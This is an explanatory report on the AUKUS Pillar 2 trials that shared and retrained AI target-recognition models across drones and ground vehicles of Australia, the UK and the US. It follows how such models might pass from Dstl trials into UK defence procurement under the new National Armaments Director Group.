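# AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trials and their route into UK defence procurement

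## What AUKUS Pillar 2 is and who buys equipment for the British forces

AUKUS is a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its best-known project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand, Pillar 2, covers advanced military technology. Since 2023, the three countries have flown drones and driven ground vehicles that run artificial intelligence (AI) models supplied by one another. These Pillar 2 trials are called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). AUKUS has no purchasing arm, so a model that performs well in a trial reaches British units only if the UK Ministry of Defence decides to buy it. Until recently the ministry bought equipment through an agency called Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), which it has merged into a larger organisation.

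### Origin and the two pillars

President Joe Biden and prime ministers Scott Morrison and Boris Johnson announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021), they said they aimed for closer diplomatic, security and defence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific. They also promised to share more technology and integrate their defence research, industries and supply chains more closely.

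The three leaders did not name an adversary. In *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a briefing for the US Congress, Nicastro (2024) noted that official US statements mostly describe abstract goals, while analysts and some politicians have spoken more directly about China. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, cited "China's growing assertiveness" when the submarine plan was announced in March 2023.

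Pillar 1 is the submarine programme. It has one main customer and a definite product, and it will take decades. Under the latest plan, Australia would acquire three Virginia-class submarines already in American service, according to a ministers' statement of 30 May 2026 printed in Naval News' *AUKUS Partners Announce Changes To Submarine Agreement* (2026). Britain and Australia are also developing a new class, SSN-AUKUS.

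Pillar 2 has no single product. It began with the four subjects in the founding statement (cyber, AI, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities), and the governments had added four more by April 2022, when the White House's *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022) described all eight. Six are areas of technology:

- **Undersea capabilities:** mainly uncrewed underwater vehicles, which can survey the seabed, hunt mines or track submarines.
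- **Quantum technologies:** devices that exploit quantum physics, with a first focus on positioning, navigation and timing. One aim is to let forces find their way where satellite navigation fails.
- **AI and autonomy:** software that speeds up military decisions, and machines that can carry out tasks with little human steering.
- **Advanced cyber:** protection of critical communications and operations systems against cyber attack, and stronger cyber security among naval suppliers.
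- **Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities:** manoeuvrable weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, and defences against them.
- **Electronic warfare:** use of the electromagnetic spectrum for military ends, such as jamming an enemy's radios or resisting its jamming.

The remaining two workstreams support the others. "Innovation" is meant to bring commercial technology into military use faster. "Information sharing" is meant to let the three governments pass sensitive material to each other, which all six technical areas need.

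The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) still counted eight priority areas for Pillar 2 in January 2026, and noted that some current and former officials wanted to narrow them to a specific project or mission. In April, the House of Commons Defence Committee described Pillar 2's start as disappointing. In May, the AUKUS defence ministers chose an undersea project as the first "signature project". According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country will first develop its own payloads (the sensors, weapons and other equipment that an underwater drone carries) that also fit the others' vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. Joint development will follow. The earlier AI trials tried a similar idea with software instead of payloads.

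### The AI and Autonomy Working Group

A working group of officials from the three countries runs each of the eight lines of work. In 2022 the White House gave the AI and autonomy group the early tasks of speeding up the adoption of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and making them more resilient in "contested environments", meaning places where an enemy is jamming, deceiving or shooting at them. The "resilient" in RAAIT comes from the second task.

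The head of the UK's Defence AI Centre, Commodore Rachel Singleton, was British lead of the group in August 2024, when the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* named the public bodies that had joined that year's trial. Five of them matter most here:

- The **Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)** is the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It organised the first AUKUS AI trial.
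- The **Defence AI Centre** is the ministry's hub for spreading the use of AI across the British forces. Dstl supplies part of its expertise.
- The **Defence Science and Technology Group** is the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence.
- The **US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL)** develops and tests new technology for the air force.
- The **Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office** sits in the Pentagon. When Nicastro described it in 2024, it wrote the US defence department's strategy for data and AI, built the shared infrastructure and helped to spread successful tools.

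Britain and the United States had signed a partnership on autonomy and AI in December 2020, nine months before AUKUS was formed. AFRL led the American side, working with Dstl, the British laboratory.

Three of the five are research organisations, and the other two promote and coordinate the use of AI. None of them is the main buyer of equipment for its country's forces, so nobody is committed to paying for a technology just because the working group decides it is good.

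### What an AI model is, and why it travels well

In these trials, an AI model is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data, such as video from a drone's camera. Engineers collect many images and label the vehicles in them by type. A training program then adjusts the model's many numerical values until its answers match the labels. The trained model can take a new frame of video and return a vehicle's position, its type ("tank", "truck") and usually a confidence score. The same approach works on sound. For example, Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft in work on finding submarines.

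A model's training examples determine what it can recognise. If the enemy brings a new type of vehicle, or the forces move from desert to snow, accuracy is likely to fall. Engineers then have to retrain the model. They gather and label examples of the new target or conditions, run the training again, check the result and load the revised model onto the machine. This can take months in an ordinary programme. At the first AUKUS trial, in April 2023, the three countries retrained models while the aircraft were in the air, according to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*.

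A trained model is a file, so one country can send a copy to another over a network in minutes, at almost no cost. An improved model can reach every compatible machine in the three countries as quickly as they can download it. Supplying another drone takes longer because somebody has to build and ship it, stock spare parts and train people to repair it, and the receiving country's authorities have to clear it to fly.

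Model interchange means running one country's model on another country's vehicle or aircraft, and the hard part is making the two compatible. The receiving vehicle needs a computer powerful enough to run the model and a camera whose pictures resemble those in the training data. It also needs software that feeds the pictures to the model and sends the answers to an operator's screen in a form the rest of the system can use. This takes agreed interfaces and a good deal of engineering beforehand. In GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official then in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, said that each nation used to build separate models from its own data for its own platforms, whereas RAAIT aims to let any combination of data, model and platform work across all three countries.

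The governments expect sharing to spare them from paying three times for the same software and to widen the training data. Sablon told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because its systems no longer learned "based solely on US operational data". The argument for wider data seems the better one, since a model built on one country's recordings inherits the gaps in them, and spending more on the software won't fill those gaps. But easily shared files can also leak easily, and US arms-export rules cover military software and technical data as well as hardware.

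### DE&S and the National Armaments Director Group

DE&S turned British military needs into contracts. It became an executive agency in April 2014, so it stayed inside the Ministry of Defence but had its own board and more freedom over staff and pay than an ordinary department. From its headquarters near Bristol, it bought, stored, maintained and disposed of nearly everything the forces use, from fighter jets to food.

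Defence Equipment & Support spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support in the year to 31 March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). About half went on new equipment and half on supporting what the forces already had. The budget was £15.870 billion, and the agency attributed the underspend to factors including changed project schedules, supply-chain disruption and competition for industrial capacity. It had 11,777 civilian and military staff and 666 live projects, 27 of them in the government's portfolio of major projects. It managed 2,555 contracts, 609 of them placed during the year.

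The ministry gave most of the equipment budget to the Front Line Commands (the Royal Navy, the British Army, the Royal Air Force and the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command) rather than to DE&S. Each command agreed a plan with DE&S that set out what it wanted, at what price and by when. Even if a new drone impressed DE&S, it would not be bought unless a command wanted it enough to give up something else for it.

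Both the agency and the budget have since moved. In 2025 the ministry began bringing its science, procurement, export and support bodies together in the National Armaments Director Group (NAD Group). *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure* (Markson, 2026) reports that Start, chief executive of DE&S since 2022, took on the job of setting up the group in March 2025 and handed the directorship to Rupert Pearce that October. DE&S joined on 1 April 2025 and completed its integration on 1 April 2026.

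Defence Equipment & Support remains an executive agency "for next year", that is 2026-27, and its staff keep their terms of employment. The ministry is still reviewing what happens after that. The agency's board has handed its oversight to an advisory board for the whole Group, and the interim chief executive has left. The agency is now mostly a legal and administrative arrangement that lets the work continue under the old delegated powers.

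National Armaments Materiel now does this work. It is the new name for the agency's delivery arm, which supplied equipment and supported it through its life. The office that received new requests and set up projects has become National Armaments Plans and Portfolios. Dstl is also in the Group, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* places it in a third branch, National Armaments Innovation, beside UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which was formed in 2025 to bring new technology into the forces.

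The Group also takes over the equipment budget from the commands in 2026-27. It will run a single investment budget in place of eight separate ones, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*. This may matter more for RAAIT than the new names, because the laboratory that tests the models, the branch that would buy them and the money to pay for them are now under one director. Before the reform, a project had to move from one organisation to another at each step. It is too early to judge whether the change makes those steps easier in practice.

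### Research, trial, purchase and fielding

New military technology passes through four stages on its way to a British unit.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it in Britain | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists build a model or vehicle and test it under controlled conditions | Dstl, with companies and universities | A prototype |
| Trial | Soldiers and scientists run the prototype in realistic conditions for a limited time | Dstl, with military units | Evidence of how well it works |
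| Purchase | The ministry sets a requirement, commits money and signs a contract | National Armaments Materiel, formerly DE&S | A supplier with a duty to deliver |
| Fielding | Units receive the equipment, train with it and use it regularly | The Royal Navy, British Army and Royal Air Force | A capability that commanders can plan around |

The widest gap is between trial and purchase, because a trial can show whether something works without providing a customer for it. David Nockels, the official who leads Australia's part in Pillar 2, made this point in June 2026 in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*. He said Australia deliberately pays for Pillar 2 through its normal defence investment programme because the work needs "an owner at the end" who wants the capability and will put it into service. He added that few contracts would be for Pillar 2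 signature projects alone. An outsider who searches for "AUKUS contracts" may therefore find little even where governments are spending money, and has to look for a national programme that has adopted the technology.

Besides delivery, fielding equipment requires trained crews, spares, repairs and a documented argument that the equipment is safe to use. An AI model also needs retraining for as long as it is in service, so somebody has to collect and label fresh data, then test and approve each new version. When a new version comes from an ally, British officials have to decide how far to rely on the ally's tests.

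Official announcements blur these stages, mainly by using the word "deploy" loosely. The US Department of Defense used "deployed" in its account of the April 2023 trial to mean that the models had run on aircraft during a demonstration. Nockels used the same word for algorithms that ran on an Australian patrol aircraft in an exercise in July 2025. Neither the demonstration nor the exercise counts as fielding. The UK government was more careful in August 2024, when it said that RAAIT technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". That put the technology at the trial stage, before purchase.

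## The trials: sharing and retraining AI models across three countries

The three countries built on the "AI toolbox", an earlier British-American project that scientists from AFRL and Dstl developed before Australia joined. The first three-country trial took place in England in April 2023. Later trials were held in South Australia, the United States and Queensland, and the work moved from detecting and tracking vehicles to simulated strikes.

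### The AI toolbox and ICE4, 2022

The toolbox is a collection of models, with the data and software for making new ones. An early demonstration combined 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 British and American datasets and five automated workflows for training and retraining, according to the US Air Force's *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*. Those figures don't measure how well any of the algorithms recognised anything. Some of the contracts were small. In its *Serapis Tasking Form*, Dstl asked the consultancy Frazer-Nash for two months of toolbox work in early 2022, on a budget of about £100,000.

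In November 2022, 30 British and American specialists took the toolbox to Fort Irwin in California for Project Convergence, a large experiment led by the US Army. They gathered data from both countries' drones and ground vehicles, and trained models on powerful computers they had brought into the field, AFRL reported. They wrote "model cards", which describe each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses so that a soldier can pick a suitable one. According to the UK government, the cards also warned users about the risks of applying an algorithm outside its planned use. These warnings matter more when the user comes from another country and had no part in training the model.

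Some of the team moved on to Salisbury Plain, a British Army training area in southern England, for a December trial called Integrated Concept Evaluation 4 (ICE4). They loaded jointly developed algorithms onto a swarm of British drones. They then retrained a model at the ground station and sent it to the drones in flight, which AFRL called a first for the UK.

Salisbury CND (2023), a local anti-nuclear campaign group, identified the drones as Ghosts, made by the British company Blue Bear. It took the toolbox trials as proof that the world urgently needs controls on lethal autonomous weapons. AFRL described no weapons on the drones at ICE4, so the group's worry is about how the software may be used later, since software that finds tanks for a scout can also find them for a missile.

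### Upavon, April 2023

Australia joined for the next trial, at Upavon airfield in Wiltshire. More than 70 soldiers, officials and contractors took part during April, and delegations from the three governments watched on the 28th. The task was to detect and track military vehicles in real time with a swarm of drones.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), officials named seven types of vehicle but did not separate the searchers from the targets. Most of them are easy to sort:

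| Vehicle | What it is | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bear Ghost | British drone | Carried sensors and ran models |
| Boeing/Insitu CT220 | Australian drone | Carried sensors and ran models |
| Challenger 2 | British tank | Target |
| Warrior | British armoured vehicle | Target |
| FV433 Abbot | Self-propelled gun, hired commercially | Target |
| OT-90 | Infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc | Target |
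| Viking | Uncrewed ground vehicle | Unclear |

The two drones are the most certain to have carried the AI models, because the ministry said that the teams flew their models on "different national UAVs" (uncrewed aerial vehicles). The old gun, which was hired, and the Eastern Bloc fighting vehicle were probably there for the drones to observe, as there is no other obvious reason to obtain them. The Viking could have carried a camera, served as a target or done both.

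The list includes no American vehicles, although the ministry did not present it as complete. The United States sent AFRL, the army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and a Pentagon research office, and its main contribution may well have been models and people.

#### How the loop works

The governments described the work at Upavon only in fragments. Read alongside the accounts of the toolbox, the fragments fit a loop of five steps:

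1. Drones record images of the vehicles that matter to the mission. If a target is new, the existing datasets may hold few pictures of it, so somebody has to film it first.
2. People mark the target in each image and give it a name from an agreed list.
3. Engineers retrain the model and test it on the old targets as well as the new one, because a model that learns a new target can get worse at those it already knew.
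4. The engineers send the revised model to the aircraft, where it replaces the earlier version.
5. They pass the same model to the other two countries, which run it on their own drones.

*Aukus looks to drive AI into military capabilities* (Forces News, 2023) reported that the teams at Upavon used this loop to improve recognition of known targets and to add new ones that emerged during the trial. Hugh Jeffrey, a senior Australian defence official, told the UK Ministry of Defence that the partners shared the updated models "immediately".

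Labelling takes much of the human effort. A few months after Upavon, Australia's defence scientists sought up to three data engineers to prepare images for Pillar 2 models, according to iTnews' *Defence making data prep moves under 'opaque' AUKUS pillar*. They were to draw up a common set of labels, find gaps in the data that later exercises could fill, and look into automating the job. Common labels matter a good deal for sharing because if one country tags the OT-90 as a "BMP" and another as an "infantry fighting vehicle", a model trained on both sets of images learns different names for the same vehicle.

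#### "Live retraining of models in flight"

British officials used this phrase for one of the trial's achievements. The ICE4 procedure suggests that the models were retrained on the ground while the drones were flying, although the phrase could also mean that the drones retrained their own models on board. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) wrote of "live retraining at the edge". The edge means machines close to where the data arises rather than in a distant data centre, so it would include a ground station beside the runway. Training also needs far more computing power than running a finished model, and a small drone has little to spare.

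None of the three governments has stated which computer did the retraining at Upavon, so this remains an inference. It matters in practice because a swarm that depends on a ground station for new models needs engineers nearby and a working data link.

The British-American team had already updated a model in flight at ICE4, four months before Upavon. The algorithms at ICE4 were joint, but all the drones were British. At Upavon, Australia joined and the partners ran models on one another's aircraft. The US Department of Defense made the narrow but believable claim that this was the first use of AI developed by all three countries on coalition systems for a surveillance and reconnaissance mission under Pillar 2.

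#### What "world first" can show

The British and Australian governments announced "world firsts", while the US Department of Defense wrote only of "several firsts for the trilateral". Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) attributed the claim of world firsts to the British ministry. The American wording is better, because no other country could have exchanged models "between AUKUS nations", and nobody can rule out that another country had already done the same kind of retraining in secret.

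Even if both claims of a first are correct, they show only that something worked at least once, in conditions the organisers chose. To judge how well it worked, an outsider would need to know what share of the targets the drones found and how often they raised false alarms, before and after retraining. It would also help to know how long each update took and how much accuracy a model lost when it moved to a partner's drone with a different camera.

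The governments have published none of these figures, and no account of failures, for Upavon or any of the later trials. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because detection rates would help an enemy hide its vehicles. But without the figures, the public cannot tell whether the technology is nearly ready or only performs well on a prepared airfield.

### TORVICE, late 2023

The second trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), dealt with enemy interference and took place at Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Official accounts date it to late 2023. A British ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament mentions an October demonstration in South Australia, which was evidently this trial.

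Britain and the United States supplied robotic ground vehicles, and Australia carried out the attacks on them. Some of the vehicles stood in for self-driving missile launchers on long-range strike missions, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), but none carried weapons. Others represented ordinary uncrewed ground vehicles. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* says the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", including scouting routes.

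Australian scientists attacked the robotic vehicles with electronic warfare, which can cut the radio links between vehicles and operators, and with lasers, which can dazzle a camera. They also interfered with positioning, navigation and timing, the service that GPS provides. A vehicle that loses this service may stop or drive to the wrong place. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) gives two tests of success: whether the vehicles completed their missions and whether they kept their network connected.

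The announcements don't mention any exchange or retraining of models at TORVICE. The partners pooled machines, methods of attack and what they learned. The trial is still relevant to the Upavon loop, because an enemy who can jam the link to a drone can also stop a new model from reaching it.

TORVICE was probably the more informative of the two tests. Guy Powell, Dstl's technical authority for the trial, told the UK government that "we need to understand how robust these systems are". Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon spoke of "rigorous red teaming", in which a friendly team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The published accounts describe the trial's design, but the governments have not disclosed how many missions the vehicles completed, which attack did the most harm or what the engineers fixed afterwards.

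### RAAIT at Project Convergence, early 2024

The drones returned to Project Convergence in February and March 2024, according to Janes, and the governments announced the trial on 9 August. Each country flew several drones in the same airspace. These included Australia's XT-8, which appears in a photograph in Osborne's *AUKUS Partners Trial AI Technologies In Uncrewed Air Systems*. A joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft, as at Upavon.

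This time the three countries' systems exchanged control as well as data. The UK government did not explain what "control" covered. It could mean that an operator steered another country's drone, or only that one system could hand a task to another.

The mission had also changed. At Upavon the drones had looked for vehicles and followed them. The UK government said the drones at Project Convergence "allow a human operator to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The strikes were simulated, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), though the British announcement did not make this clear.

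British officials also called the trial the first use of autonomy and AI sensing "in a real-time military environment", although they had said in 2023 that the Upavon swarm tracked targets in real time. The difference may be that Project Convergence was a large multinational exercise. The British Army sent around 500 people, most of whom presumably did not work on RAAIT. Officials also reported "significant improvements" since April 2023, but did not say what had improved or by how much.

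#### Human control

In the official descriptions, the AI helps find and identify targets, and a person decides what to do about them. The UK government promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control". Diplomats and campaigners have argued for years over what "meaningful human control" requires without agreeing on a definition. Adding "context-appropriate" makes the promise even less specific, because it lets the amount of control vary with the situation.

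The accounts of the trial lack the details needed to judge how much the operator decided, such as what the operator saw and how much time they had. An operator watching the drone's video could notice that the model had labelled a tractor as a tank, but one who saw only a labelled marker on a map would have to trust the model. One stated purpose of the technology was to identify enemy targets faster, and a commander could use the time saved either to check the target or to strike sooner. A simulated strike can't show which a unit under fire would choose.

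### The series after 2024

In July 2025 the partners took "Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies", as the Australian Department of Defence called it, to Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia. The name differs slightly from the one used for the 2024 RAAIT trial, but the initials are the same and the work is plainly a continuation. Under the direction of a military headquarters, personnel from the three countries used air, land and sea systems to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. They flew reconnaissance missions and, as in 2024, simulated the strikes.

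In March 2026 the partners returned to Salisbury Plain for the British Army's annual Warfighting Experiment. The British and Australian accounts describe their work there as part of AUKUS without mentioning RAAIT, but the method is similar to RAAIT's. Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the partners could retrain models in the field and swap them quickly "through common standards".

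The experiment lasted three weeks, two of them for planning and preparation. In the third, the three nations took turns flying missions. Soldiers from each country gave the drones an area to search, and the drones divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent pictures back to a handheld or similar device. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called the software "pretty simple". The targets were in woodland, where trees hide much of a vehicle's outline, and it rained almost throughout. Operators repeatedly confirmed what the drones had found, which helped to refine the models.

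The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) rates the exchange of data as the biggest achievement. When a British swarm gathered intelligence, a British server passed it straight to American and Australian servers. The three countries also pooled training images. An Irish Guards drone pilot who had been entering pictures of battlefield objects called the work "a mammoth task", which suggests labelling was still largely manual three years after Upavon.

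Another form of human control was a set of rules fixed beforehand, which the three countries had to agree on. The team compared a swarm to a soldier who needs clear orders about what is and isn't allowed. Unlike an operator's decision about each target, this kind of control depends on how well the people writing the rules foresee what the drones will meet.

Colonel Jake Penley, who heads the Australian Army's office for robotic systems, said that autonomous systems were "no longer experimental", but an experiment with six drones over a wet wood is weak support for that. The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested both the operators and the limits of the equipment, so somebody must have recorded how both performed. Neither army has published the results. The British Army plans a much bigger experiment in 2027, mixing real and virtual drones to reach the numbers that a battle might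 involve.

### The October 2026 demonstration off California

The most recent Pillar 2 demonstration belongs to a separate series, Maritime Big Play, which tests uncrewed systems at sea. In October 2024, participants controlled vessels off the American coast from Jervis Bay in Australia, and vessels near Jervis Bay from the United States. A round at the end of 2025 tested around 30 technologies on Australia's east coast. For 2026, the partners were working towards a shared approach to command-and-control software and a common baseline for using autonomous equipment, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026).

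The October 2026 exercise off San Diego involved both crewed and autonomous systems, according to *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026). Australia's contribution was payloads. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026), issued just before the exercise, announced work to fit new payloads to two underwater drones, Ghost Shark and Speartooth, and to an uncrewed surface vessel, Bluebottle. The ministers gave supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as examples of payloads, and said some of the new payloads would go to San Diego, without saying which.

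Two British companies with UKDI funding, SEA and DAS, demonstrated software, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). SEA's planning tool predicts how well underwater communications will work in a given place. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so underwater vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which bends as the water's temperature and saltiness change. DAS's program lets a group of underwater drones divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command centre. It is meant for places where communications are poor or an enemy is blocking them, which is much the same problem the ground vehicles faced at TORVICE.

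None of these announcements mentions retraining a recognition model or running one country's model on another's vessel, so the demonstration adds little to the evidence on RAAIT. It does show how long testing can continue, even for a company that already has a military customer. SEA's tool builds on systems that have supported the Royal Navy for more than twenty years, but the company still described the San Diego demonstration as a chance to "further test, refine and evolve the technology".

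## From trial to purchase: how shared AI is meant to reach British units

After a trial run by Dstl, an innovation team develops the technology with a military user before any purchase. The Ministry of Defence has reorganised both this development work and purchasing since the trials began.

### From Future Capability Innovation to UKDI

Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S) gave the development step to Future Capability Innovation (FCI), a team of more than 100 people. According to DE&S's *Future Capability Innovation (FCI)*, Dstl and the commands' innovation hubs ran experiments, FCI explored the ideas that did well, and DE&S's delivery teams took over those worth buying. FCI usually worked before a formal purchase began. It helped commanders decide what to ask for and looked for technical and commercial problems early.

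RAAIT would have suited FCI well, because FCI's robotics centre worked on uncrewed aircraft, remotely operated vehicles for platoons and autonomous resupply. But FCI didn't run the long programmes that equip whole units, so even its successful projects needed a delivery team to adopt them.

On 1 July 2025 the ministry moved FCI into UKDI, along with the commands' innovation hubs and two other innovation bodies. The UK government's *A new era for Defence Innovation* gives UKDI a ringfenced budget of at least £400 million a year and a target of being fully operational by July 2026. Ringfencing should stop the ministry from diverting the money when a large project overruns, but it doesn't reserve any for AUKUS, so RAAIT has to compete with every other new technology.

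Five months after the launch, UKDI still had no permanent leader. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, could not tell MPs how senior the post would be. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he did explain who decides what:

- The Military Strategic Headquarters, under the Chief of the Defence Staff, sets out what the forces need and when they need it.
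- The NAD Group sets priorities for meeting those needs and buys the equipment. It also holds the investment budget from 2026-27.
- UKDI takes its priorities from the Group.
- National Armaments Materiel, the former delivery arm of DE&S, handles the main equipment contracts.

Pollard said the ministry was trying to give the NAD Group a result to achieve rather than a long list of specifications. That should help a technology like RAAIT, which would fit badly into a specification for a particular drone but could meet a need such as "find hidden vehicles faster", provided the headquarters names such a need first.

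### RAAIT and the 2024 target

The AUKUS defence ministers said in December 2023 that RAAIT would enter national programmes in 2024. By August 2024 the British government had replaced the date with a condition, "once proven".

No British programme, contract or budget line for RAAIT appears in the government's announcements of the trials, or in the contract figures that officials gave MPs in December 2025. One may still exist, since the ministry could have adopted the models under another name or kept the purchase secret. But the House of Commons Defence Committee hearing was a good opportunity to mention a success, and Air Marshal Tim Jones, the deputy chief of the defence staff for force development, told MPs there that "we are not scaling these things yet", referring to Pillar 2 technologies in general.

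Jones counted 10 contracts in the AI and autonomy programmes, worth £13 million in total and involving eight British companies. They average £1.3 million, which would pay for research or trials but would not equip many units. He didn't say how many of the ten concerned RAAIT.

The ministry spends far more on military AI elsewhere. Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a £900 million framework covering 26 suppliers of AI decision support for ASGARD, a British Army programme. The government has also set aside £4 billion for autonomy. A general shortage of money therefore can't explain why RAAIT has no visible programme.

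An AUKUS label may also describe something that a government was going to buy anyway. Samira Braund of ADS Group, a trade association, told MPs that current programmes had "become AUKUS programmes" without dedicated Pillar 2 funding, the UK Defence Journal reported.

A completed purchase decision is usually easier to recognise. *AUKUS Pillar II developments* (McHerron, 2026) reports that Australia is spending 176 million Australian dollars on 40 more Bluebottle surface drones, which will bring its navy's Bluebottle fleet to 55. The product, quantity, price and user are all public for this purchase, but none of them are for RAAIT.

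### The patrol-aircraft algorithms

The British algorithms that processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft in 2023 had a better starting point because anti-submarine crews already exist and have more data than they can easily study. Dstl expected the work to allow "timely high-volume data analysis". All three countries also fly the same patrol aircraft, the Boeing P-8 Poseidon, so an algorithm needs less adaptation when one country shares it with another.

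Two later examples of this kind of work are public. Algorithms ran on an Australian patrol aircraft during the July 2025 exercise, but it is unclear whether they were developed from the British ones. In November 2025, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the prime minister's special representative for AUKUS, told the UK Parliament that there was "some work" on AI and on sharing data between sonar buoys, which aircraft drop to listen for submarines. He added that the partners needed to take Pillar 2 further.

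The work apparently continued and may have spread to a second country's aircraft. Two years after a successful first use, Lovegrove, the prime minister's representative, still described it as work in progress. Neither he nor Dstl said that British crews were using the algorithms on ordinary patrols.

### The undersea payloads

The project on payloads for underwater drones, announced in May 2026, looks more like a purchase from the start. Richard Marles, the Australian deputy prime minister, said the three countries were putting in "real money" (Australian Department of Defence, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026).

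| | RAAIT | Undersea payloads |
|---|---|---|
| User | Soldiers took part in trials, but officials have named no British unit that will receive it | The three countries' fleets of underwater drones |
| Date | National programmes in 2024 | First deliveries in 2027 |
| Product | AI models, and a method for retraining and exchanging them | Sensors, weapons and other equipment that fit the partners' drones |

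The payload project has the clearer user and product, but neither is as definite as it seems. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* lists uses that include surveillance, strike, logistics, mine countermeasures, electronic warfare and protecting seabed infrastructure. No single payload will serve all these uses, and someone still has to choose which payload to buy first.

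In *AUKUS launches first Pillar 2 underwater tech project*, UK Defence Journal expected the first capabilities "in service by 2027", whereas the UK government promised that delivery would start in 2027. A navy can take delivery of a sensor well before its crews are ready to use it. Each country will also begin with its own payloads, so the 2027 deliveries could arrive on time without including a joint product.

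In a September 2026 trial in UK waters, the United Kingdom and the United States fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, an experimental 12-metre British underwater drone. Neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together.

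### Why models fit ordinary procurement badly

CSIS notes that the ministry still puts AI through an acquisition cycle designed for physical equipment. A tank changes little in the six months after it passes its acceptance test, but an AI model may become less accurate in that time even if nobody alters it.

In April 2026 the ministry opened a fast lane meant to award contracts for software, AI and off-the-shelf products within three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Comparing the two figures overstates the improvement, since the old average presumably includes complicated equipment that would never qualify for the fast lane. The figures also cover only the time to contract award, and much of the difficulty with AI comes afterwards.

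The ministry's own policy requires staff to monitor a model's performance and check it again after any modification. According to CSIS, contracts do not yet set out these duties in concrete terms. The standard intellectual property conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data or model weights, the numerical values that a model learns. Without rights to both, the ministry may have to return to the original supplier and pay the supplier's price whenever it wants to retrain the model.

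The brief recommends better training for procurement staff, a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, and a permanent footing for the AI Model Arena, where the ministry tests models in realistic and hostile conditions. It also wants a British market of independent firms that can check military AI. Its proposals for contracts bear most directly on RAAIT:

- The ministry would secure rights to the training data, weights and test data, and a neutral third party would keep copies in case the supplier failed or refused access.
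- The contract would pay for monitoring, retraining and updates throughout the model's service life, from a protected budget.
- It would list the events that prompt a decision on retraining, such as falling accuracy or incident reports from operators, and name the person who decides.
- Routine updates would go through a shorter approval process than changes to a model's design or to the conditions in which it works.

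These terms are sensible, and the funded upkeep is probably the most important, since an unfunded duty to retrain is easy to postpone. But the rule on routine updates would be hard to apply to RAAIT, whose teams added new targets during the trial at Upavon. Under the CSIS distinction, a new vehicle in familiar terrain might count as routine, while a move from English grassland to the Arctic probably would not. Even a short approval process could take too long for soldiers who need the revised model the same day. The ministry might have to approve the retraining method beforehand and limit what engineers may change in the field.

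A contract with a British company can't settle all the rights to a jointly owned model. If an Australian government laboratory trained part of the model, the British supplier cannot grant rights to the Australian data. The three governments would need to agree who may use the pooled images, who pays to label new ones, and whose test results to accept.

### The Defence Committee's verdict and the government's defence

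The House of Commons Defence Committee published its report on AUKUS on 28 April 2026. In passages quoted in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), the committee called progress on shared technology "inadequate" and said Pillar 2 was "rapidly losing credibility". It concluded that Pillar 2 had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", according to London Loves Business' *MPs warn AUKUS risks collapse amid funding delays and submarine shortages*. The committee wanted the three countries to agree on priority programmes, deliver them quickly, and put off admitting new partners until they had tangible results.

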